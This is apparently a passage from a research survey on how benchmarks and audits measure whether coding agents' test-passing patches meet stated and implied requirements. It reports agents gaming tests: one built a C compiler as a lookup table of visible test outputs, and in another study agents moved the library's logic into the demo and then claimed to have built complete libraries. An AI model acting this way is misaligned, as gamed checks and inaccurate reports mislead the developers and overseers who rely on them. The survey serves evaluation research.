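Cognition, which built the benchmark, also sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents. Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how Cognition tests Claude models inside Devin.

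The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The agent gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, along with a short task description, about a third as long as those in an earlier benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Lu and colleagues measure each quality with a different method.

| What the rubric checks | How the benchmark checks it |
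|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model may first adapt to the agent's code |
| Existing features still work, and the code meets the project's build and style rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The tests must fail on the original, unrepaired code |
| The change stays within scope | Limits on files and lines changed, sometimes with a language model judging where the edits fall |
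| The code is well written | A language model compares the change with a written criterion |

The third check guards against empty tests by running each new test on the unrepaired code. An agent could fix the invoice date and add a test that only confirms that the page loads. That test would pass with or without the bug, so it wouldn't catch the bug if it came back.

Hidden tests can also have the opposite problem and reject good work. If the agent gives a new function a different name from the one in the reference solution, an ordinary test fails because it can't find the function. A tool called mutagent solves this by using a language model to adjust such details, in either the tests or the program, before the tests run.

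The maintainers also test their own rubrics by trying to pass with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, then writing a valid alternative to see whether the rubric unfairly rejects it. Lu and colleagues say FrontierCode improves on earlier benchmarks by 81%, but in one place they apply the figure only to false positives and in another to all grading errors.

A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it satisfies 95% of the rubric. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies, so a change that satisfies 80% scores 0.8.

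An average score is therefore different from a merge rate. Since no change can score more than 1, a model that averages 45% must have cleared all the blockers in at least 45% of its attempts. If its successful changes averaged 0.8, the share would be about 56%. The score also doesn't show how many of the failures would have passed ordinary tests, because blockers cover basic correctness as well as scope and quality.

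When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The last score is weak evidence of how the model does in everyday work, because those 50 tasks were chosen for their difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later revision gives a score of zero to any attempt that made unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

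### Testing for thoroughness

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) puts more weight on thoroughness. It contrasts its short requests with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of part of a Python library. That prompt lists the features the agent can leave out, describes the hidden tests and specifies that the program must treat the number 1 and the value `True` as equal. An agent can do well on that task by following instructions closely, whereas FrontierCode is meant to test what an agent does when the instructions are incomplete.

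They define a thoroughness criterion as one that concerns correctness and that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. This excludes matters of taste and anything the agent had no way of knowing. The remaining failures are changes that appear to do what the request asked but leave a serious fault in place or introduce a new one.

One criterion, fixing every instance of a bug, closely matches the invoice example, where the request describes the fault in one code path and doesn't mention a related path with the same fault. To meet this criterion, the agent has to understand the cause well enough to recognise it elsewhere, and then search for other instances.

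Cognition also lists unstated expectations that have more to do with maintainability. An agent should reuse the abstractions a project already has, follow its conventions and write tests that can catch bugs. Failing to meet one of these expectations may cause no visible fault for a long time.

All eight models that the company compared scored lower on the new version, and most of them scored much lower.

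| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

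The comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding and other areas.

The new tasks are also harder in other ways, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of poor thoroughness. Their reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. Extra blockers lower scores even when a model is just as careful. If a model had a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, it would clear all ten in one task about 60% of the time, but all fourteen in another only 49% of the time.

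SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third place to sixth, which is some reassurance that the company didn't design the new version to favor its product. The large drop also fits the earlier argument that a training penalty for cost, which SWE-2 had, discourages extra searching. But Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped by similar amounts, and the comparison doesn't separate the penalty's effect from other differences between the models.

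### A check from outside

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Toptal, a network of freelance professionals, and provides a comparison independent of Cognition. Engineers wrote its 100 tasks for code bases they knew well, and had to ask themselves whether they would merge the result. The typical request is 148 words long, while the typical reference solution adds or removes 471 lines, so the agent has to work out a lot for itself.

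The rules for authors sensibly distinguish hard tasks from unfair ones. A task may depend on an unwritten convention if the agent can discover it in the repository, but not on a fact that the repository doesn't contain. It also may not require a particular implementation unless the request hints at it.

Seven models each attempted every task five times. With partial credit included, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in only 26.6% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final tasks because current models did poorly on them, so models would probably score higher on an ordinary workload.

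These scores are higher than FrontierCode's partly because the grading is more lenient. Failing a blocker caps the score, for example at 0.6, whereas in FrontierCode it results in a zero. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", which do reduce the score to zero, for instance if the agent edits the repository's own tests.

Blockers lowered the score in 7.8% of all attempts, and gates reduced another 2.3% to zero. Maintainers wouldn't necessarily have merged the other 90%, because the 7.8% excludes attempts that failed a blocker but already scored below its limit. For example, a limit of 0.6 doesn't lower the score of an attempt that earns 0.4 on its other criteria.

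Strong models lost more marks this way than weak ones because they had more marks to lose. In one task, agents had to change how cancelling a job affects its outcome in Asynq, a system for running background jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked sixth overall, averaged 75.6%.

Working longer doesn't seem to make an agent more thorough on its own. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per attempt and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160, yet they scored about the same. Even among attempts by the same model, the number of steps had little relation to the score. But agents may take more steps on harder tasks, which would hide any benefit from the extra work.

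### Missed consequences or matters of taste?

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* is useful for this question because its scoring leaves little room for taste. Nearly all its criteria are checks that a computer can run, and those that a language model judges carry just 0.85% of the total weight. Without the blockers and gates, Claude Opus 5.5 would still have missed 29% of the available marks. Failing everything the language model judged would account for less than one of those 29 points, so the code lost marks mostly because it didn't do something it should have done.

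The 29 points may not all be failures of foresight, because the criteria cover both requirements stated in the request and ones the agent had to infer, and the published scores combine them. The core functionality complaints in METR's study also combine the two. Together, these results make it unlikely that reviewers reject agents' code mainly because of style, but they don't show what percentage of the problems were consequences the agent should have foreseen.

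Reviewers' verdicts still depend partly on taste. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write documentation for users, asked maintainers to comment on changes without telling them the source. The maintainers had different editorial priorities, all defensible. Most of these studies use one maintainer per repository, so their scores partly measure how well an agent matches that person's preferences. FrontierCode's rubrics have the same weakness where they go beyond correctness or set the scope of a fix.

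Failures of foresight are also harder to correct in review than matters of taste. If a maintainer dislikes a function's name, the agent can change it in seconds, but the maintainer has to notice the neglected receipt page before asking for a fix. Human reviewers miss such things too. When Cognition audited the solutions it had taken from real projects, it often found overlooked edge cases, and in 80% of the tasks the final reference solution differs from the one in the original pull request. One of its auditing agents found a security vulnerability in a project's own implementation, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

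## How often does test-passing code break requirements that were stated or implied?

Reviewers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough to merge, but a failing test shows a specific error. Several research groups have therefore written extra tests for patches that benchmarks had marked correct. The audit by Yao and colleagues, which covers the most recent models, found errors in 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%).

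### Writing a fair test

A new test can easily be unfair. A test written from the request alone may contain the tester's own mistake, while one that looks for any difference between the patch and the reference solution will also fail patches for harmless differences in incidental behaviour. Yao and colleagues built TestJack, which uses two language-model agents to take the requirement from the request and then check the test using the reference solution.

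1. An audit agent sets up three copies of the repository: one with the patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. Official tests that pass even on the unrepaired copy are no evidence that the patch works.
2. The agent breaks the request into small, checkable requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It searches the patch for code that the official tests never run, for signs of gaming such as hard-coded answers, and for ordinary bugs.
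4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the behaviour that the request requires. The test has to pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch.
5. It writes a report that cites the requirement and explains why the official tests missed the fault.
6. A reviewer agent judges each test again with the request as its only authority, and rejects any test that demands something the request doesn't. One surviving test is enough to refute the patch.

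In one task, agents had to add stepped slices to a small programming language, which let a programmer replace every second element of a list or work through it backwards. One patch that passed the official tests copied the new values into the list one at a time. This goes wrong when somebody assigns a list to its own reverse:

```
a = [1, 2, 3]
a[::-1] = a          should give [3, 2, 1]

copy a[0] into a[2]  gives [1, 2, 1]
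copy a[1] into a[1]  gives [1, 2, 1]
copy a[2] into a[0]  gives [1, 2, 1]
```

The first step overwrites the 3, so it is gone by the last step. The official tests only assign separate lists, such as `[50, 30, 10]`, which the copying doesn't change. Copying the list before starting would fix the bug.

### One patch in three

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
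| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The overall figure mostly reflects one benchmark, DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refuted patches. Without it, the rate would be 18.6%. DeepSWE's 113 tasks and their tests were written from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with old pull requests. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on only two tasks.

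The rate can be high even when agents meet most requirements, because breaking one is enough to refute a patch. The audit agent is told to expect between 15 and 60 checkable requirements in a typical task, and small risks add up across them, as with FrontierCode's blockers. A patch with an independent 98.6% chance of meeting each of 40 requirements will break at least one about 43% of the time, which is roughly the DeepSWE rate. Counting refuted patches also ignores severity, so a missing database column counts the same as an obscure error in cookie handling.

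The audit also has no human baseline. The reference solution passes every accepted test by design, so the audit doesn't measure how often an ordinary programmer's patch would fail the same checks. The human baseline mattered a great deal in METR's study because maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches.

Yao and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their language-model auditors against human judgements. Running each test on the reference solution prevents wrong expectations, but the reviewer agent can still infer a requirement that isn't in the request. The auditors may equally have missed faults, since strong models in Zhang's experiment were poor at spotting the mistakes of models in their own class.

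### Stated or implied?

Yao and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,545 patches broke a stated requirement and how many broke an implied one. In most of the cases they describe in detail, a sentence in the request covers the fault, but they chose those cases as illustrations.

One of them concerns HTTPX, a Python library for making web requests. The agents had to add a new container for cookies that would work anywhere the library accepts cookies. The official tests supply the container when they create a client, the object that sends requests, but never when they send a single request. Of the 42 patches that passed, nine crash when the container is supplied with a single request. The requirement was stated, but the agents had to find out which places "anywhere" included. This resembles the problem of missing a second instance of the same bug.

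Another patch for the same task copied cookies from an older container using a function that cannot pass on the Secure flag, which restricts a cookie to encrypted connections. The copied cookies lost the flag, so the program could send them unencrypted. The official tests check copying and the flag separately, but not together. In total, the auditors refuted 24 of the 42 patches.

Whether a requirement is stated or implied is therefore a poor guide to how much foresight a task needs. TestJack treats a requirement as explicit if the audit agent can quote a clause that states it, but a broad clause can cover many situations, and identifying them is the hard part. The reversed list is one example, since its clause concerns negative steps in general.

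When the agent can't find a clause to quote for a requirement, TestJack excuses models for skipping it if more than half of them do. A model counts as skipping a requirement if most of its passing patches for the task fail the new test.

The rule makes sense when the request leaves a choice open. One task was to add alerts to Updo, a monitoring program. Updo had to report a recovery after a set number of successful checks, but the request didn't specify whether to reset the count of successes before or after reporting. The reference solution resets it first, so it reports a count of 0. All seven passing patches report 2, which is just as reasonable.

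It works badly when most models share the weakness. Suppose six models each write ten patches for the invoice bug that pass the tests. Nothing in the request points to the receipt page, and each model either always fixes that page or never does.

| Models that overlook the receipt page | Faulty patches | Patches the rule refutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 of 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 of 6 | 40 | 0 |
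| 6 of 6 | 60 | 0 |

Once a fourth model also misses the page, the number of refuted patches drops from 30 to zero, even though the code is worse. If training on tests causes every model to miss the same requirement, the rule will attribute the failure to a vague prompt. The audit is therefore much better at finding faults that only some models have than at finding the shared faults that worry critics of test-based rewards.

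The problem is most severe for the two SWE-bench collections, where one model, GPT-5.6-sol, wrote all the patches, making two attempts at each task. With only one model, any implied requirement that it missed in every passing attempt would count as ambiguous. It is unclear whether Yao and colleagues applied the rule to these collections, because their list of vague prompts covers only the other three benchmarks. If they did, almost all the broken requirements behind the 7.6% and 29.2% rates were stated ones.

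On DeepSWE, the rule marked at least one requirement as ambiguous in 29 of the 113 tasks. A less intensive version of the audit gives some idea of how much such cases affect the results. It examines a few patches for each task, then runs every accepted test on all the other patches. On the three benchmarks where Yao and colleagues tried both versions, this one rejected 63.6% of the passing patches, compared with 43.2% for the full audit, and the full audit confirmed only about half of those rejections. They attribute most of the disagreement to underspecified prompts. A better way to resolve these cases would be to give experienced engineers the request and the repository, but not the reference solution, and ask what they would take to be required.

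### Tests written without seeing the patch

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) strengthen a benchmark's tests before looking at any agent's work. In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, they make small changes to the reference solution that alter what it does, then run the official tests on each altered version. In 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least one altered version still passed. They then write new tests to catch the altered versions.

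One of their examples is an unusually clear case of a missed consequence. Django, a framework for building websites, has a function `escape()` that turns special characters into codes that are safe to show on a web page. The issue was a request to change the format of those codes. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in text into links, and has to reverse the escaping first. The human fix updated both functions, but an agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still decoded the old format. The official tests check only the output of `escape()`, so the patch passed.

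With the new tests, the share of tasks solved by the top ten agents fell by between 4.2% and 9.0%. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter tests to the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%) from 30 leaderboard agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

TestJack refuted only 7.6% of patches on this benchmark, even though it could examine each one. The difference probably has several causes. The patches in *SWE-ABS* are from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.6-sol is a newer model that may make fewer mistakes or remember more of the original fixes. Some of the stricter tests may also require incidental behaviour, because the method derives its expectations from the reference solution. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and corrected such tests in 53 of them. Leaving those tasks out lowers the rejection rate to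 15.2%. When Yao and colleagues ran the same method on three other benchmarks, their audit confirmed only about half of its rejections.

It can be hard to tell whether a requirement was implied. In one case, the request was to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL command-line client. The human fix converts the password to text first, because the new method accepts only text. The official test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, though they fail if the password was entered as a number. A careful programmer might foresee that, but it's also easy to argue that the request didn't cover it.

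Yu and colleagues also classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that agents write shallow fixes because training rewards them for passing tests, but they didn't compare models trained in different ways.

### When features have to work together

Most tasks in these audits are changes to an existing program. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 complete programs from a specification and some starter code. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel.

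The agent can run a set of visible tests as often as it likes, and each of them checks one feature. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification tells the agent that the features will have to work together, so this is a stated requirement that no visible test checks. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference as

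gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

The gap tends to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grows by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, such as from 5,000 to 50,000 lines (the paper's summary gives 28 points). The gap in a typical run may grow by a different amount. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

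The growing gap may partly reflect thinner testing rather than program size itself. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and those over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger programs are about nine times as long, so they have far more code per test.

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap". In one clear case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run, a real compiler, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the search chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

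But such exploits were rare. The most common failure was a program whose features worked alone but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues write that this is not deliberate reward hacking. A gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear without any gaming, because a query that needs three features fails if any one of them does.

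Two other results suggest that much of the gap reflects limited ability, so "integration gap" would be a more accurate name. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they passed about as many visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also got mixed results when they made tests of combined features visible. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work when it could see tests for it. But the gap hardly changed on several other tasks, and it grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

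The agents in this experiment used the visible tests while they worked, but the models were not trained on them. The results therefore show what happens when an agent works towards a set of tests, but not whether earlier training on tests made it less careful.

Outside the experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a well-known collection of more than 900 C programs to check its progress. The compiler passes the whole collection and handles over 97% of the valid programs that combine several features. But it often accepts invalid programs, which the collection doesn't include. For example, it will compile a call that passes three values to a function that takes two. Rejecting such mistakes is a basic requirement for a compiler, yet neither the model nor its supervisor made sure that this one did so.

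### Tests that demand too much

Hidden tests can also fail good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rate applies only to the hard tasks selected for the audit. If every other task were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

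In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one way of writing the solution. In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code needed to show the types that programmers had declared. The human fix happened to include a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a correct patch without that function fails.

Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. For example, the fix for a mathematical function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, dealt with three issues. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so an agent that does exactly what the description asks will fail.

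Passing a wide test isn't necessarily evidence of foresight. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option, `edit_only`, that the request didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of Django.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline classified 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers classified 34.1% as broken. The engineers looked for tests that accept incomplete work as well as tests that demand too much. They listed accepting incomplete work as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while the pipeline listed it in 4.1%. These figures are compatible with TestJack's refutation of 29.2% of the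 passing patches on the same benchmark, because TestJack counted patches rather than tasks and searched each patch for faults, while OpenAI reviewed in depth only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged.

Tests can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones, and correcting only one of these errors leaves an agent's score biased. After removing the refuted patches, Yao and colleagues lower GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on SWE-bench Pro from 51.4% to 36.4%. They didn't re-examine the 711 patches that had failed the official tests, some of which may have been correct. Gerek and colleagues describe a likely example from SWE-bench Verified, in which Django crashed when a user entered an out-of-range year. Thirteen of fifteen agents handled the error in the same place where Django already handles other invalid dates. All fifteen failed because the test expected the text "0-0-0", which the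 issue never mentioned.

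## Do agents fail to see the problem, or see it and leave it?

An agent that fixes a fault on the invoice page but leaves the same fault on the receipt page may have had no way of knowing that receipts mattered, never opened the receipt code, read it without recognising the fault, or seen the fault and carried on. The patch looks the same in all four cases, so reviewing it or running hidden tests won't show which one occurred. The cause matters because a clearer request helps an agent that lacks information but does little for one that notices faults and ignores them.

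| Explanation | What happened with the receipt page | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the context | Nothing it could read showed that receipts mattered | The missing fact is in neither the specification nor the repository |
| It cannot infer the consequence | It read the receipt code and didn't recognise the fault | It still can't find the fault after somebody says there is one |
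| It does not look | It never opened the receipt code | It finds the fault once somebody tells it to search or shows it a failing test |
| It notices and does nothing | It saw the fault and finished anyway | Its reasoning or messages mention the fault, but the patch leaves it in place |

These explanations overlap. An agent may fail to search because it suspects nothing, and suspecting a problem already takes some inference. Neglect is the hardest to prove, since a model can notice a fault without mentioning it.

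### Was the information available?

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features in stages that followed each feature's actual development in its repository. At every stage, the agent received a requirements document and a list of the names and formats to use, then extended its earlier code without being told whether that code had passed the hidden tests. The agents passed 62.7% of the first stages but finished only 28.5% of the features. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and finished 49.3% of features.

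To find out whether the agents had lacked information, Wang and colleagues sampled 60 failed stages. In all of them, the agent's own tests had covered every listed requirement and passed. The researchers then traced where the first failing expectation in each stage came from.

| Where the agent could have found it | Stages |
|---|---|
| A sentence in the current or an earlier specification | 34 |
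| An inference from the specifications | 12 |
| An inference from the starting repository | 14 |

In every case in the sample, the agent had some way of knowing about the problem. More than half of the failures concerned stated requirements, which take no foresight to notice.

A larger set of failures is harder to interpret. Some hidden tests did not compile, usually because the agent's code didn't match the interface they needed. Of the missing names, 44.1% appeared in the current specification and 30.5% in an earlier one. The remaining quarter appeared in neither, so the agent would have had to find them elsewhere, if it could find them at all.

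Agents can also lose information when a harness shortens the older parts of a long session, but that seems to be a minor cause here. Among stages with a similar number of tool calls, those with and without shortening differed by only 5 or 6 percentage points in how often the new behaviour worked. By comparison, the gap between stages that followed a success and stages that followed a failure was 47.6 points.

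The benchmark can't show how often context is missing in ordinary work, because Wang and colleagues removed five candidate tasks whose tests required unspecified behaviour. Real requests are less complete. Of 8,728 programming sessions recorded at Tencent, where most of the researchers work, 43.5% included a follow-up message from the user. A model classified 30.1% of the first follow-ups as adding a constraint and 19.7% as clarifying a requirement. Some of those users must have supplied facts that no agent could have guessed, while others probably spelled out what a careful colleague would have inferred.

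In a short post, Mechanize, a company that works on training environments for AI models, argues that poor "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and want, is one of the main things keeping models from being good software engineers (Mechanize, 2026). On this view, models can fix a specific, reproducible bug but struggle to anticipate what users want.

In an earlier essay from the company, *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) offer a reason. They point out that a pull request is easy to grade with a comprehensive set of tests, but it is much harder to grade whether an agent has avoided decisions that will be hard to undo, or has served a customer who has no full technical specification in mind. They expect richer training environments, which their company supplies, to close the gap. Both texts are opinion and contain no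 measurements.

*TOM-SWE* applies the same idea by pairing a coding agent with a second agent that infers the user's goals, constraints and preferences from instructions and past sessions, remembers them, and advises the coding agent. If misreading users is the main weakness, the second agent should help most with implied requirements.

Mechanize's view fits the multi-line warning well, since an agent would have had to consider why a maintainer wants every warning to go through one function. It fits the 34 stated requirements badly, because an agent can follow a sentence in the document it has just read without imagining what anyone wants.

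### Does it help to say that something is wrong?

One way to separate weak inference from a failure to look is to tell a model that a program is faulty and see whether it can find the fault. Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VIBEPASS* with twelve models and 173 faulty solutions to contest-style programming problems. Language models had written the solutions, and each solution passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests.

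In one version of the exercise, the researchers told the model that the program had a bug and asked for a test that would expose it, consisting of an input and the correct output. In the other, the model first had to decide whether the program was correct, and wrote a test only if it judged the program incorrect.

On average, the models exposed the bug in 61.3% of cases when they were warned about it and in 49.9% when they weren't. The size of the improvement varied widely between models. GPT-5 nano went from 17.9% to 52.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 went only from 75.1% to 79.8%.

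Bansal and colleagues split the programs by whether each model had recognised the fault unaided. After being warned that something was wrong, the models exposed an average of 71.2% of the faults they had already recognised, but only 33.6% of those they had missed. The warning was therefore enough for about a third of the missed faults, which suggests that the models hadn't looked hard enough for them. The other two-thirds look more like failures of inference.

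The models had the most trouble working out how the program could go wrong. They wrote valid inputs 86.4% of the time, and 78.1% of their tests combined a valid input with the right expected output. But only 63.8% of their tests had an input on which the faulty program and a correct one gave different answers. Suppose the invoice bug swaps the day and the month. A test that uses 5 May is valid and has the right expected output, but it can't reveal the bug because the day and the month are both 5.

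A poor test can also make repairs worse. When the models had to write their own test before repairing a program, their average repair rate fell from 58.6% to 51.8%. Tests that exposed the fault led to good repairs, but the models did worse with a test that missed it than with no test.

Contest programs are short, and the model gets the whole program and the full problem description at once. It has little to search for, so the exercise probably understates how often agents fail to look. In a repository, the receipt page may be in a file that the agent has no particular reason to open.

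The exercise also doesn't compare what a model misses while writing with what it catches while reviewing, because the models reviewed code from many authors. In Zhang's experiment, models did judge their own solutions, but only modestly better than chance. Telling an agent to be careful while it writes also has limits, since most working solutions in *AuraForge* were vulnerable despite security reminders.

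The most direct test would be to have a model write a repository change and then review that change in a fresh session, with and without a warning. None of these experiments does this. On the evidence so far, a second look by the same model should catch some of its oversights and miss many others.

### What changes when agents can run the tests?

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, Microsoft, June 2026) tested two agents on the same task while varying what they could check their work against. The agents were given an existing data table, a web component that lets users sort rows, select them and resize columns. It was written in the web framework React, and the agents had to rebuild it as a library of reusable parts for another framework, Angular. They could read and run the original, so they didn't have to guess how the table should behave.

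Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each made three attempts under each of three conditions, for a total of 18 runs. A set of 222 tests operated the finished table in a browser.

- Without access to the tests, the agent had to verify its own work and stop when it believed the library was complete.
- With access and a warning, it could run the tests as often as it liked and saw the name and result of each one, but not the code. Its instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
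- With access and no warning, the instructions dropped that phrase and some of the guidance on how to work.

Browser tests can't run on a library alone. They need a demo, a small application that puts the library's parts on a page. Ma and colleagues therefore checked whether the demo used the library for selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation, or implemented these behaviours itself.

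| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | GPT-5.5, tests passed | Runs in which the demo did some of the library's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Access with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Access without a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access, the agents built real but unfinished libraries. They wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, but did not test the interactive behaviour in a browser as a user would. One Claude run considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its table lacked 33 of the 222 behaviours.

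The best explanation for these runs is that the agents didn't look for the problems. They had enough context, because they had the original to compare with. They also had the ability, because the same models got almost everything right once they could see which tests failed.

But the name of a failing test also shows where to look, which is often the hard part. And the agents worked much longer when they used the tests. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with access to the tests and about 17 to 27 without. The one GPT-5.5 run that had access but never ran the tests finished in about nine minutes and scored 161, much like the runs without access.

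Running the tests led to a different failure. Many of the agents put the sorting, selection and resizing code in the demo, although the task explicitly asked for reusable building blocks, not a demo. One GPT-5.5 run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library. Its closing message still listed standalone parts for the table among the things it had built.

Ma and colleagues confirmed the pattern by disabling parts of the libraries. In the library from one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the resizing function with one that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

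The table makes the difference between the conditions look clearer than it is. In 12 of the 20 areas where the demo did the work, the library had its own version, which the demo never used but which may well work. In the other eight, the library had no working version. The runs without access couldn't bypass their libraries this way, because Ma and colleagues wrote the demos for them afterwards. The instructions without the warning also differed in several other ways, so the rise from two runs to five may not be due to the warning alone. The experiment used one task and two agents, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

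Without access to the tests, every Claude run included 10 or 11 files of its own tests and the file needed to publish the library. None of the six runs with access included either, even though four of them kept all the audited behaviour in the library. An agent with a ready-made definition of success seems to drop whatever falls outside it. If the equal-reward argument is right, we would expect this from models trained on tests, but Ma and colleagues did not compare models with different training.

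It is unclear whether the agents knew what they were leaving out. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew the difference between the tests and the task. Ma and colleagues see signs that agents didn't know in their closing messages, which describe complete libraries that the code doesn't contain. But an agent that knew about the gap and chose not to mention it could write the same message. The researchers could read only summaries of the models' reasoning, because the providers encrypt the rest.

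### How well do agents check their own work?

Agents do test their code without being asked, so the quality of their checks matters more than whether they check at all. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 90 tasks that consist only of writing tests for existing programs. The researchers ran each agent's tests on the working program, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that does nothing useful. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second. The tests also had to cover the cases listed in a rubric. The best agent in this May 2026 comparison, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded in 44.4% of its attempts.

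One task involved the function that applies a user's rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document management program. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the program had already seen, for which it should do nothing and return zero. The stub in the broken program also does nothing and returns zero, so the test passed. The reference tests fail on the stub because they use cases where the function should act, such as marking an unread message as read or deleting one.

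Raghavendra and colleagues found that in many failed attempts, agents tested the normal case with weak checks and rarely tested what a function should not do or what it should leave unchanged. A reviewer looking for side effects would check those things first. Writing more tests didn't help, and the better models wrote fewer but more precise ones.

More exploration may help a little. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made roughly one and a half to two times as many tool calls in their makers' own harnesses as in a minimal harness. GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 38.0% in the minimal harness to 43.5% in its maker's, and Claude's rose from 31.8% to 34.9%. The harnesses differ in other ways too, so the extra exploration may not explain the whole improvement.

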